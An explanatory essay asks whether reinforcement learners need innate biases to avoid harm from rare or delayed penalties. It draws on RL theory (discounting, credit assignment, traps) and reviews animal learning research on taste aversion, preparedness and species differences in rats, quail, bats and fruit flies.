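# Do reinforcement learners need innate biases to avoid harm from sparse or delayed penalties?

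## What does the question ask?

In reinforcement learning, an animal or a computer program acts, receives rewards or penalties, and changes its behaviour accordingly. This works less well when penalties are rare or come late. For example, if an animal eats twenty foods in a day and falls ill that night, it cannot easily tell which food to avoid the next day.

An animal that falls ill after eating twenty foods can't tell from that one illness what caused it. If exactly one food is to blame, there are twenty possibilities. If any combination of foods could be to blame, there are $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, even without counting the water, the place or anything the animal caught from its neighbours. If there is a single culprit, the animal could find it by eating one suspect a day, which would cause at most one more illness but may take nineteen days. Eating half of the remaining suspects each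 day would take at most five days, but the animal would be ill on about half of them. Both plans assume that the poison works every time, that the illness comes before the next day's test and that the animal survives it, and the problem is hard when one of these assumptions fails.

People often settle on the cause of a harm without testing the alternatives. In 1966 the psychologist Martin Seligman ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise and began to vomit about six hours later. Seligman (1980) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the sauce tasted foul to him from then on, though he had nothing against the steak or the white plates. A single trial had given him an aversion to the sauce, which was very probably not the cause. He knew that stomach flu was going around, yet the aversion was still there thirteen years later. Since nothing in the evidence from that evening singled out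 the sauce, something in Seligman must have done so. The question is whether a learner needs a bias of this kind, present before its own experience, to avoid harm.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each step, the learner is in some state (its situation, as far as it can perceive it), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A penalty is a negative reward. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward over the long run, which may mean getting less at the next step.

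Most algorithms get there by estimating values. The value of an action in a given state is the total reward that the learner can expect after taking it. "Total" needs a convention, because a run may have no fixed end. The usual convention, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, is to multiply the weight of an outcome by a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, for each further step of delay:

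$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the learner becomes more far-sighted. Suppose a penalty of −100 arrives fifty steps after the act that causes it. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts as about −61 in the decision. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts as about −0.6, so an immediate reward of 1 outweighs it, and the learner will keep taking that reward even if it predicts the penalty perfectly. A learner can therefore fail to avoid a delayed penalty because it has not found the cause or because discounting gives the penalty almost no weight, and more experience fixes only the first problem.

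The learner estimates values from experience, so it must sometimes explore, which means taking actions whose results it does not yet know. Exploration takes time and means forgoing some reward. When penalties are at stake, it can also cause harm, because a plain trial-and-error learner finds out that an act is dangerous by doing it.

### Rare, late and irreversible harm

Sparse outcomes and delayed outcomes are different problems, but researchers often treat them as one. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises this practice. Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier act or event caused a later reward or penalty.

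A sparse penalty occurs on few of the occasions when the learner acts. For example, a worn light switch might give a shock on one touch in two hundred. The shock comes at once and its cause is obvious, but the learner lacks data, because it has about a 61% chance of touching the switch a hundred times without a shock. The survey's formal measure of sparsity is how much knowing the action changes the forecast of the outcome, under whichever way of behaving makes that change largest. For the switch, the forecast hardly changes, since avoiding a shock is certain if the learner doesn't touch it and 99.5% likely if it does.

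A delayed penalty arrives well after the act that caused it, with other acts and events in between. If a berry always causes illness six hours later, the animal gets plenty of data, but each illness could be blamed on any of several earlier acts. Nothing the animal does after swallowing the berry changes the result, so it has to ignore those later acts. Most methods of credit assignment do this poorly because, according to the survey, they rely on recency, giving an act more credit or blame the closer it is to the outcome. By that rule, the animal with the twenty foods should give up whatever it ate last. Some penalties are both sparse and delayed. Asbestos, for example, causes disease in a minority of those who breathe it, and does so decades later.

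A penalty can be rare or delayed whether or not the learner can recover from it. A learner recovers from an ordinary shock or a night of vomiting, and learns something from it. A trap is a state from which it cannot recover, whatever it does next. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes traps as a set of states from which no state outside the set can be reached. Death is the clearest example. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning reward functions, gives a milder one, in which a robot that should push an object across a table pushes it off the edge, and no later movement can complete the task. The environment may give no penalty at the moment of the mistake, so a learner can enter a trap without being penalized right away. The robot's trap lasts only for that attempt, because an engineer can put the object back on the table and let the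 robot try again, whereas an animal that has eaten a deadly mushroom cannot start over.

### Every learner has some bias

Taken literally, the question has the answer yes, because every learner needs an inductive bias, which is anything other than its own data that makes it favour some conclusions over others. The standard argument, made by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980 and restated in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), is that many generalisations always fit the observations equally well, so a learner cannot choose among them by checking which ones fit. Suppose the animal has tested eighteen of its foods and found them harmless. The remaining two could both be safe, both be poisonous, or be one of each, which makes four possibilities that all fit what it has seen. A rule that guesses "safe" for both foods and a rule that guesses "poisonous" for both do equally well across the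 four. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this result. As the textbook chapter *Limitations* explains, for any two predictors, each does better than the other on new cases in the same number of possible worlds that fit the data. Only a belief about which worlds are more likely can give a reason to prefer one predictor. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) concludes that every approach to learning amounts to a bet on what the world is like.

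A bias can lead a learner to generalise wrongly. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* adds that at least one of the generalisations open to a biased learner gets every new case wrong. So the argument shows that some bias is unavoidable, but gives no reason to think that any particular bias helps.

The dispute is over which biases a learner should have and how specific they should be. Recency is a very general bias, as is the assumption that similar foods have similar effects. The assumption that flavours cause illness is narrower, and a fixed aversion to one pattern of coloured rings, on a snake the animal has never met, is narrower still. *How to Shift Bias*, a paper on evolution and machine learning, defines a strong bias as one that confines the learner to a small number of conclusions. It also distinguishes exclusive biases, which rule some conclusions out, from preferential biases, which only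 rank them lower and can still be overcome by enough evidence. Where harm is concerned, though, even a mild preferential bias may never be corrected, because an animal that avoids a food collects no more evidence about it.

A bias can be innate or learned. Evolution or a designer gives a learner its innate biases before it has any experience of its own. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) studies learners that acquire a bias from many related tasks, which then helps with new tasks of the same family.

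### Where an innate bias can sit

Four places matter for avoiding harm, and evidence for a bias in one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most discussed innate bias is a tendency to connect some kinds of cue with some kinds of harm more readily than others. Rats, for example, readily associate an illness with a taste but hardly at all with a light or a noise. For the animal with the twenty foods, such a bias rules out the place, the weather and the company as causes before any learning starts.

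Every reinforcement learner also has an innate bias about what counts as rewarding or punishing, since without some built-in reward or penalty it would have nothing to learn from. In software a programmer writes the reward function, and in animals the genome plays that role. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the brain's primary rewards as numerous (including food, water, sleep and parental care) and homeostatic, meaning that the same thing becomes less pleasant, or even repellent, as the animal gets more of it. Secondary rewards such as money build on the primary ones, though how they do so is an open question. An innate penalty can also shorten a delay. Many plant poisons are bitter, so an animal that dislikes bitterness from birth is penalised as soon as it tastes them, hours before the poison would take effect. Some theorists give innate rewards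 and penalties a large role. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose proposal the paper summarises, traces all human motivation to fairly simple circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and roughly estimates that the other 96% of the brain learns from scratch.

Responses can also be innate. An animal that freezes or flees at the first sign of danger does not have to learn by trial and error during an attack that grooming won't help. According to Seligman's 1970 paper on the laws of learning (abstract available in Spanish as *Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*), animals readily learn to avoid electric shock when the required response is one of their natural defenses, but learn poorly when it is a feeding response.

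Finally, evolution or a designer can tune the learning process itself: how much one experience changes behaviour, how long a delay between cause and effect the learner can handle, and how much attention it gives to what is new. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, reports that rats learn to avoid a taste when illness follows four to six hours later, and that no experiment has shown them learning across such a long delay in other kinds of learning. He also found that rats avoid unfamiliar flavours more strongly while they are ill, and that this wears off as they recover. A learner that attends to novelty can narrow down the cause of an illness with little knowledge, because if eighteen of the twenty foods are old staples, only two are left to suspect.

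Psychologists have debated these matters mainly under two names. The first, equipotentiality, is the premise that a learner can link any cue or response with any outcome about equally easily. It was a central assumption of general-process theory, which holds that the same laws of learning apply across species, cues, responses and outcomes. The premise was also convenient, because if it were true, researchers could study nearly all learning through rats pressing levers.

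Preparedness is Seligman's term for an inherited readiness to learn some associations faster than others. He placed associations on a continuum from prepared, through unprepared, to "contraprepared", which an animal learns with great difficulty or never. At the prepared end, pigeons will peck a key even when pecking doesn't affect whether grain arrives. At the contraprepared end, dogs do not learn to yawn for food. Seligman also speculated that the laws of learning might differ along the continuum. Preparedness concerns how easily an animal learns an association, so an unprepared animal may still be able to learn it.

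### What "need" could mean

On the strictest reading, a learner needs an innate bias if no guarantee of safety is possible without one. A guarantee is a proof that covers every environment of some class, usually a bound on regret, the gap between what the learner earns and what the best policy would have earned. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that most known methods with such proofs either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes in training, and concludes that only prior knowledge of the environment can remove the problem. If a learner must press one of two untried buttons, one of them deadly, any rule it uses to choose will kill it in some possible environment. But prior knowledge includes more than innate bias. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give their learner a mentor to consult,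 so it can use knowledge that it neither had at the start nor gained by trial. A learner may also avoid harm without having a guarantee that it will.

A looser reading is that learning without the bias causes too much harm. Judging this means counting injuries and deciding how many are too many, which depends on who is harmed. A program in a simulator can crash a million times and waste only electricity. The same program can't be allowed to fail that often in surgery or rescue work, and *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* notes that a simulation of such work may miss details that matter. In evolution, a species can survive with a way of learning that kills many of its members.

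The weakest reading is that the bias merely makes learning faster. Baxter's results fit this reading, since they show that a suitable bias lets a learner generalise reliably from a training set of reasonable size, while a learner with too wide a choice of hypotheses would need far more examples. Few people would dispute this, and experiments that compare how quickly two learners improve can establish it without testing the stronger readings. The readings overlap, however, when mistakes can kill. If each trial carries a 5% risk of death, a learner that needs twenty trials has a 36% chance of surviving them, and one that needs two has a 90% chance.

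## Do animals link every cue with every harm equally easily?

Research on radiation led to the discovery that rats connect illness with tastes more readily than with lights or noises. In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia was looking for biological effects of low doses. Domjan, who later ran many of the follow-up experiments, recounts that Garcia's group found almost none, except that rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber had plastic bottles and the cages had glass ones, so Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste. When his group flavoured the chamber's water with saccharin, the rats drank far less of it.

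### The bright, noisy water

The look and sound of the chamber would have been as good a clue to the radiation as the taste was. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, therefore tested whether the kind of harm determines which cue a rat learns to avoid. Rats licked at a spout that gave water with a mild taste of saccharin, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Licking produced all three cues at once, so the results could not depend on the fact that rats usually get tastes by drinking but see lights without doing anything to cause them. Some rats then received an electric shock to the feet, while others became ill from lithium (a toxin) or X-rays. After several rounds, the experimenters tested the rats with the taste alone and with the light and noise alone.

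The shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water much more than the sweet water. The rats that had been ill did the reverse.

This pattern, called a double dissociation, rules out the simplest explanations and shows that aversion depends on the particular pair of cue and harm. If each cue had a fixed strength $s$, each harm had a fixed strength $h$, and aversion grew with both, for example as $s \times h$, then the taste would need the larger $s$, because the ill rats avoided it more than the light and noise. But then the shocked rats would also have avoided the taste more, and they did the opposite. Making one harm milder wouldn't explain this, because it would weaken the aversion to both cues without changing which was stronger. Domjan points out that the result is as much about fear of lights and noises after shock as about tastes and illness, though textbooks usually present it as a peculiarity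 of poisoning.

In *Cues*, Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968) repeated the experiment with food. They gave four groups of rats pellets in which either size or flavour was the cue, followed by either shock or illness from X-rays. Rats ate less when flavour was paired with illness or size with shock, but the other two pairings had no such effect. Domjan considers this version less well controlled, because a rat can see a pellet's size without doing anything but must take the pellet into its mouth to taste it. He doubts that this mattered, because he and a colleague later found the same selectivity when rats received both kinds of cue passively.

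### Could the rats learn about sounds if they had nothing else to go on?

In the 1966 experiment the cues arrived together, so they may have competed. A rat that linked its illness to the taste might have ignored a noise that it could have learned about on its own. Larsen and Hyde (1977), in *A comparison of learned aversions to gustatory and exteroceptive cues in rats*, removed this competition. ("Exteroceptive" cues come from the outside world, such as sights and sounds.) They gave 24 rats twenty daily drinking sessions and poisoned each rat on ten of those days. For half of the rats, the water tasted different on sick days and safe days, and clicks accompanied drinking every day. For the other half, the taste was always the same, and the clicks sounded only on sick days.

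The rats with the informative taste quickly learned to drink less on sick days, but the rats with the informative sound drank the same amount on sick days as on other days, even after ten poisonings. This was true whether the injection came during the session or 45 minutes after it. Larsen and Hyde allow that these rats might have learned eventually, but saw no sign of it in twenty days.

In the same experiment's sound groups, a new and noticeable taste came before illness half the time, and the rats kept drinking. Rats that were made ill immediately drank less at first and then levelled off, while those with delayed illness did not cut down at all. So rats may not link taste with illness when the illness is unreliable, even though this is the standard example of a prepared association. Larsen and Hyde suggest that this protects rats from false alarms, which would be harmful because taste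 aversions are hard to undo. But it would also leave them exposed to a food that is poisonous half the time. The experiment had six rats in each condition and offered no safer flavour in the drinking box, so the finding needs more support.

An animal can also learn something and fail to show it. In *Reminder treatments do not alleviate cue-to-consequence deficits*, Schachtman, Kasprow and Miller (1984) looked for such hidden learning in six experiments. Rats did not avoid a tone that had been paired once with lithium, although the same tone worked as a signal for shock and the same lithium made rats avoid a taste. Reminders after the pairing did not bring out any avoidance of the tone. Van Miller, a doctoral student of Domjan's, checked whether the effect depended on measuring how much rats drink by delivering saccharin directly into the mouth and watching their reactions. When the taste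 had been paired with illness, it made them gape, shake their heads and wipe their chins. When a burst of noise had been paired with shock, it made them freeze. Neither set of reactions appeared with the other harm, so the selectivity seems to lie in what the rats learn.

### The missing controls

The 1966 and 1968 experiments had no control groups. Every rat received its cue together with a harm, so nobody could tell how much an untrained rat would have drunk or what effect the harm would have had by itself. Rats are warier of unfamiliar flavours while they are ill, which is an example of sensitization. This can look like a learned aversion even though the rat has learned no association.

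The psychologist M. E. Bitterman pressed the objection in the journal *Science* in the mid-1970s. Garcia answered in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that his group's first paper on taste aversion, from 1955, had included rats that received radiation after plain water, and that those rats did not develop an aversion to saccharin. He wrote that he was "sick of pseudoconditioning" (a near-synonym for sensitization). His answer was good for taste and illness, but they are only one of the four combinations.

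Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland made a better version of the objection in 1976. They suggested that shock might make a rat more sensitive to sights and sounds, while illness might make it more sensitive to tastes. This selective sensitization could produce the whole double dissociation without any selective learning.

Domjan and Miller found that Rescorla and Holland were right about the sensitization. Rats that had just been shocked avoided an unfamiliar light or noise but not an unfamiliar taste, and rats that were ill from lithium did the reverse. But the effect was gone five minutes after a shock and six hours after a lithium injection. Sensitization could therefore explain the 1966 result only if the trials were close together or the test came soon after the harm.

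Domjan and Miller then designed an experiment in which neither was the case. In a single trial, each rat received one cue, either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and one harm, either a shock or lithium. The next day, each rat received the other harm, so that all of them had experienced both before the test. The rats then spent three days in the apparatus without any cue or harm, which removed any fear they had of the place itself. On the sixth day, each rat could drink either from a spout that produced its cue or from one that gave plain water.

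| Cue on day 1 | What followed it | Day 2 | Drinking from the cue's spout on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Lithium | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Light | Shock | Lithium | Almost none |
| Light | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Baseline |
| Saccharin | Lithium | Shock | Almost none |
| Saccharin | Shock | Lithium | No sign of learning |
| Saccharin | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Baseline |

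The first two groups were exposed to the same light, shock and illness, and differed only in which harm followed the light. Sensitization therefore can't explain the difference in their results, or the difference between the two saccharin groups. Domjan reports that he and Miller got the same result in several more experiments with this design.

Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory, and the account of it comes from Domjan, who heads that laboratory. He is struck by how little evidence there is, counting about three thousand reports on taste aversion but fewer than a dozen papers on the selective effect, five of them his and two Garcia's. The effect is well established in rats, with a few tastes, lights, noises and textures as the cues and shock and induced illness as the harms. It is much less clear how far it extends to other cues and harms.

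### One-day-old rats

None of this shows that the bias is innate. An adult rat has eaten thousands of meals, and each time a taste came before some feeling in the gut, while sights and sounds more often came before other outside events. The rat could have learned from this which kinds of cue go with which kinds of harm. T. J. Testa argued in 1974 that rats start out closer to equipotentiality and acquire their bias in this way.

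Raising rats in a world without those statistics would be difficult, so Domjan and his colleagues tested rats too young to have much experience of the world. Rats are born with their eyes and ears closed, so the experimenters used touch as the outside cue instead of a light or a noise. They put five-day-old pups on smooth cardboard, or ran saccharin solution into their mouths, and followed this with either shock or lithium, which causes illness. Later they measured how much saccharin each pup swallowed and how long it stayed on the cardboard side of a box with towelling on the other side. Pups that had been made ill avoided the saccharin but not the cardboard, while pups that had been shocked avoided the cardboard but not the saccharin. Gemberling and Domjan (1982) found the same with one-day-old pups.

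This is the best evidence that the bias is innate. Experience could explain it only if the one-day-old pups learned the bias in the womb or during their first day of suckling, and Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible. The evidence concerns taste and touch, so the corresponding bias for sights and sounds could still depend partly on experience.

Unlike adult rats, the newborns could not learn about tastes over long delays. They acquired an aversion if the lithium came immediately, but not if it came half an hour later. So a rat can learn selectively without being able to learn over long delays, and an explanation of one ability may not explain the other.

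### How long a taste lingers

Krane and Wagner (1975) offered an explanation that needs no special link between taste and illness. A taste, or its trace in the brain, outlasts the drink. A brief shock ends while the taste is still there, so the rat experiences the taste with safety as well as with pain. Illness, by contrast, outlasts the taste. Krane and Wagner confirmed that a shock immediately after drinking produced no aversion to the taste, then found that the same shock delayed by thirty seconds did.

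That result seriously undermines the claim that rats cannot connect taste with shock. It also illustrates a general objection that Damianopoulos (1989), a critic of this whole line of research, makes in *Biological constraints revisited*. Any test of a law of learning also relies on assumptions about the set-up, such as that the animal notices the cue, the harm is strong enough, and the timing is suitable. If the animal fails to learn, it follows only that the law or one of these assumptions is false. Damianopoulos concludes that failures to learn can't establish a biological constraint unless the experimenter has identified the cause, and he applies this to the double dissociation too.

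The complaint has less force there than elsewhere. The same light worked with shock, and the same lithium worked with saccharin, so the rats noticed the cue and the harm was strong enough. What remains is a mismatch specific to the pair, and timing is the obvious candidate. Several findings suggest that timing isn't the whole story:

- Bowman (1976) replaced the slow illness with a balloon in the rat's stomach, which caused discomfort within seconds and for only some minutes. Rats still came to avoid the flavour they had drunk. Half a minute of inflation was not enough, however, either because the taste outlasted it, as Krane and Wagner would predict, or because it was too mild.
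- Garcia reports that several researchers varied the place, intensity and timing of shock to imitate the course of an illness, and that the selectivity did not change.
- The account could extend to lights and noises if these leave no trace by the time a slow illness sets in. But when Larsen and Hyde injected their rats during the session, nausea usually began within a minute, and the rats still learned nothing about the clicks.

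A related idea is that rats learn over long delays because an aftertaste is still in the mouth when the illness begins. Kwok and Boakes (2015), in *Taste aversion learning despite long delays*, think the best evidence against it is that rats can learn to avoid a drink because it is hot or cold, even when the illness comes late. A swallowed drink soon reaches body temperature, so the cue is gone before the illness begins.

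Garcia's own laboratory showed that rats can use a flavour as a signal to avoid shock (Garcia, Kovner and Green, 1970). Garcia later added that rats do this better with the smell of a flavoured drink than with its taste. He thought that a flavour becomes a warning sign when it comes before shock, but becomes disgusting when it comes before illness, so that the rat gapes, retches and rubs its chin on the floor when it meets the flavour again. Domjan notes that experimenters obtained taste–shock learning under conditions very unlike those of the selective-association experiments. The evidence therefore supports preparedness, but not the stronger claim that rats can never connect some cues with some harms.

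A strong cue can also help animals learn a weak one. Garcia describes experiments in which rats that fell ill after drinking almond-scented water hardly learned to avoid the scent. When the water was also sweet, they later avoided the scent strongly, even without the sweetness. In a similar experiment, hawks ate a black mouse and then received an injection that made them ill. Afterwards they refused both black and white mice. When the black mouse had also tasted unusual, hawks backed away from the next black mouse on sight but kept eating white ones. A narrow bias towards taste thus helped the hawks learn a visual warning that they could use before biting.

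### Biases in what an animal does

Learning what is dangerous is of little use to an animal that can't produce the right response. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, ran into this problem when they trained animals for amusement parks. "The Misbehavior of Organisms" (1961) describes animals that learned a trick for food and later drifted away from it. Pigs trained to carry wooden coins to a money box began to drop the coins and root at them. Raccoons rubbed their coins together instead of letting go. This behaviour delayed the animals' food, so reward alone can't explain it. It resembled the way each species handles food in nature, and the Brelands attributed it to instinct. Their evidence was a collection of cases, though, and Domjan observes that no one before Garcia, including the Brelands, had a convincing double dissociation.

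The reverse mistake is to take an instinct for something learned. In 1946, Guthrie and Horton put cats in a glass-sided box with a pole that opened the door when a cat brushed against it. The cats rubbed against the pole repeatedly, and for more than thirty years textbooks said they had learned to do so because it let them out. Garcia reports that Moore and Stuttard (1979) then put cats in a similar box where rubbing did nothing. The cats still rubbed against the pole, as cats do when a person comes home.

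Robert Bolles applied this thinking to danger in 1970, arguing that an animal in the wild cannot learn by trial and error to escape predators. An owl doesn't give a mouse regular warnings before it strikes, or a series of practice trials. Bolles concluded that animals stay alive because they already have effective defences, such as freezing, fleeing and fighting, which he called species-specific defence reactions. This would explain Seligman's observation that animals learn to avoid shock more easily when the required response is a natural defence than when it is a feeding response.

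This argument comes closer than any other in this literature to showing that a learner needs an innate bias, and it is strongest where the first mistake is often fatal. But the bias need not include detailed knowledge of the threat. Freezing or running at any sudden movement protects a mouse from owls even if the mouse has no innate idea of an owl. The argument also considers only what an animal can learn from attacks on itself, and some animals learn from others, as monkeys do when they acquire a fear of snakes by watching a frightened monkey.

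The laboratory evidence for Bolles's theory came largely from rats that had to press a lever when a signal warned them of shock. They did this very badly. Damianopoulos acknowledges that rats learned well with the same signals and shock when they only had to run from one compartment to another, so the signals and shock did not cause the difficulty. But he also describes a procedure, developed by Berger, in which rats learned to press the lever at a normal rate. It used intermittent shock, a longer interval between warning and shock, and a signal that marked when the rat was safe.

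Damianopoulos takes Berger's success as proof that the earlier failures came from badly chosen procedures, but it could equally support Bolles. Damianopoulos himself suggests that the safety signal may have worked by interrupting the rats' freezing and attempts to escape, which had interfered with pressing. If so, innate responses had kept the rats from solving the task until Berger's procedure overcame them. An innate defence that protects a rat from owls can thus prevent it from avoiding a harm that requires a different response.

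Damianopoulos also objects that these explanations are circular. If the only sign that a response is a natural defence is that rats learn it quickly, then calling it a natural defence doesn't explain why they do. He grants that Bolles later tried to define defence reactions in another way. An observer can avoid this circularity by recording what untrained rats do when frightened and predicting from that which responses they will learn easily.

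### Snakes and spiders

People develop phobias of snakes, spiders and heights much more often than of cars and electrical sockets, although cars and sockets do more harm in a modern city. Seligman proposed in 1971 that this is because evolution has made humans ready to learn fears of things that threatened their ancestors, which he called preparedness. From the 1970s, Arne Öhman and his colleagues in Sweden tested the idea with conditioning experiments. They showed volunteers pictures of snakes or spiders, or of harmless things such as flowers and mushrooms, and followed some pictures with a mild electric shock. They measured fear by how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating. Their main claim was that after the shocks stopped, the learned response to snakes and spiders took longer to fade, a process called extinction, than the response to flowers and mushrooms.

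The effect has not replicated consistently. Åhs and colleagues (2018) reviewed roughly thirty experiments that compared extinction in this way, and only about a third found that responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer. This doesn't prove that there is no effect, because small experiments often miss real ones. But the human conditioning experiments support preparedness far less strongly than the rat experiments do.

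Even the positive results have other explanations. The psychologist Graham Davey argued that people come to the laboratory already expecting bad things to follow snakes. Volunteers told to expect shocks rate a shock as more likely after a picture of a snake than after a picture of a flower, even before they have received any. This expectation could come from stories, parents and films as easily as from evolution.

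Another possibility is that snakes attract more attention. People find a picture of a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes, and a cue that stands out should be easier to connect with any harm. The double dissociation ruled out this cue-strength explanation for rats, but most of the human experiments can't, because they used only one kind of harm. Ruling it out would require a second harm that people connect more readily with flowers or mushrooms than with snakes. The extra attention might itself be innate, but people could still learn about snakes by the same rules as about anything else.

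## Do species differ in what they learn to avoid, and how do the differences arise?

Rats connect illness with tastes, but a bird that finds its food by sight might do better to connect illness with colours. Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral (1971) gave rats and bobwhite quail water that was both sour and blue, and half an hour later made them ill with a drug. Afterwards the rats avoided sour water but not blue water, while the quail mainly avoided blue water.

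Quail can learn about tastes, though. When sourness was the only new cue, they avoided it after one illness. Martin (1974), in *Reciprocal Effects of Latent Inhibition Between Taste and Visual Cues*, studied how taste and visual cues compete. Quail that drank both blue water and sour water before falling ill did not learn to avoid the sour water, but those that drank plain tap water with the sour water did. Guinea pigs showed the opposite priority, connecting red water with illness only when they had not also drunk something sweet.

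Martin also let some of the quail drink blue water for up to sixteen days before the poisoning. These birds did not avoid the blue water afterwards, which makes sense because it had been safe many times. But they didn't avoid the sour water either, even though it was the only new drink, so they seem to have learned nothing useful from the poisoning. A bias towards one kind of cue can therefore keep an animal from learning to avoid something harmful that it could recognize only by another kind of cue.

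### Senses, motivation or association?

A difference in thirst would change how much an animal drinks overall but not which of two cues it avoids, so it can't explain the contrast between rats and quail. A difference in eyesight might explain part of it. Rats see colour poorly, and a blue tint is much less conspicuous to them than the flashing light they learned to fear in Garcia and Koelling's experiment. The quail's greater reliance on colour is harder to explain by a weak sense of taste, since they could taste the acid and learn to avoid it. But the colour may have been more noticeable to them than the taste, and an experiment with only one harm can't rule that out.

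Rats also learn to avoid visual cues more readily when the cues are part of the food. Galef and Dalrymple, in *Toxicosis-based aversions to visual cues in rats*, found that after being ill, rats avoided the look of a food more strongly than the look of the bin or chamber where they had eaten it. In many earlier experiments the lights and noises came from the apparatus, which may partly explain why the rats failed to learn about them.

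Differences in the senses may also explain results in other birds. Gaston (1980) made chicks ill after they drank coloured sugar water, and they learned to avoid it by its colour. They did not learn to avoid it when taste was the only new cue. The chicks may have a stronger version of the quail's bias, or they may have barely tasted the sugar, because chickens lack a gene that mammals need to taste it.

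Garcia's explanation for the rats' bias was anatomical, that nerves from the tongue and the gut meet at the same place in the brainstem. That cannot be the whole explanation if quail, chickens, monkeys and guinea pigs can all connect illness with how a drink looks. Martin preferred Paul Rozin and James Kalat's (1971) proposal that each species connects illness with the cues it uses to recognise food. An observer can find out what those cues are without making the animal ill, so this isn't circular. But rats and quail differ in so many ways that comparing them can hardly test the proposal.

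### A bat with one food

Closer relatives make a better comparison. Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef (2003) tested one insect-eating bat species, two fruit-eating species and the common vampire bat, which eats only blood. The first three readily learned to avoid a new flavour that came before illness, but the vampire bats did not.

The bats did not all get the same flavour. According to Science News' *Vampire bats don’t learn from bad lunch*, the vampire bats drank cow blood with citric acid, while the other species ate food with cinnamon. This would be a serious flaw in the comparison if citric acid were a poor cue for bats in general, or if vampire bats couldn't taste it. McNitt and Trail (2006), in *Lack of Taste Aversion in Vampire Bats*, report evidence against both. Fruit bats formed strong aversions to food with citric acid, and vampire bats that had not been poisoned drank less of the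 acid blood than of plain blood. Live Science's *Blood-Only Diet Numbed Vampire Bat's Taste Buds* describes vampire bats as unable to taste sweet or savoury flavours and hardly able to detect bitterness, but does not list sourness among these deficits.

Hunger might also explain the result, since a vampire bat starves after a few nights without blood and might drink blood it had learned to distrust. But McNitt and Trail describe the bats as also having plain blood on offer, so a bat with an aversion could have fed without touching the acid. It is harder to know whether the drug made vampire bats feel as ill as the other bats. An experimenter could test whether the drug makes vampire bats avoid something else, such as a place.

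If the difference does lie in the association, diet is the likely reason. Vampire bats drink fresh blood from living animals, so their food seldom poisons them, and a bat that refuses blood has nothing else to eat. *The role of past experience in development of feeding behavior*, a study of young vampire bats, treats the missing aversion as an ability the species lost when its diet narrowed. It also notes that vampire bats have some of the largest brains of any bats for their body size, which makes a general weakness in learning an unlikely explanation. But the common vampire is only one species, so it can't show that narrow diets usually have this effect.

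Bats also differ in what they learn about rewards. The blog post *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016) describes a nectar-feeding bat that can learn the location of food in a single visit, but needed more than 5,000 trials to choose the rewarded one of two shapes 85% of the time, because it kept choosing the side where the food had been. An insect-eating bat learned after one accident that a round bowl held mealworms, and kept attacking the bowl when it was empty and had been moved. Nectar bats can evidently perceive shape, since they use it to recognise flowers. Flowers stay in one place while insects move around, which would explain why the nectar bat relies on place and the insect-eating bat on shape. However, these experiments used different procedures, and the post calls for a study that tests many species with the same one.

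### When does readiness to learn pay?

Comparisons between living species show the result of evolution, but researchers have to guess at the process. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) instead predicted when preparedness should evolve, then tried to evolve it in fruit flies. Dunlap told her university, UMSL, that earlier explanations had been made only in hindsight.

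The main variable in the model is reliability, meaning how consistently a cue, an action and a consequence have occurred together in a population's past. Individuals that learn readily from a reliable cue leave more offspring, whereas learning from an unreliable cue causes mistakes.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. A fly has to lay 100 eggs on one of two dishes, and eggs on the wrong dish will die. The dishes differ in smell and in colour. Earlier, the fly tasted quinine, a bitter chemical, on a dish with one of the smells and one of the colours. Let $q_o$ be the probability that avoiding that smell now leads to the safe dish, let $q_c$ be the same probability for colour, and suppose that the two cues err independently. A fly that learns only about smell will save $100q_o$ eggs on average. A fly that learns equally well about both cues will follow them when they agree and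 choose at random when they conflict, so it finds the safe dish with probability

$$q_o q_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[q_o(1-q_c) + (1-q_o)q_c\right] = \frac{q_o+q_c}{2}$$

Suppose smell is right 95% of the time and colour 50%, which is no better than chance. Out of 100 eggs, the smell learner saves 95 and the even-handed learner saves 72.5. The even-handed learner loses 22.5 more eggs because it also learns about colour. If both cues are right 95% of the time, both flies save 95 eggs and the bias has no benefit.

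A fly could in principle learn which cue to trust by comparing many experiences, but this fly has tasted quinine only once. Its inherited readiness to learn about smells, which reflects its ancestors' experience, makes up for the missing data. Preparedness could help with sparse penalties in this way.

### Forty generations of flies

To test the model, Dunlap and Stephens kept populations of fruit flies in four artificial worlds. Flies met quinine at one of two egg-laying sites, which differed in odour and colour, and did best if they later avoided the site with the reliable cue they had met alongside quinine. In one world only odour was reliable, in another only colour, in the third both, and in the fourth neither. *“Prepared learning” in bats* reports ten populations in each world and describes the unreliable cue as half as reliable as the reliable one; with two sites to choose from, a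 cue that is right half the time is no better than chance.

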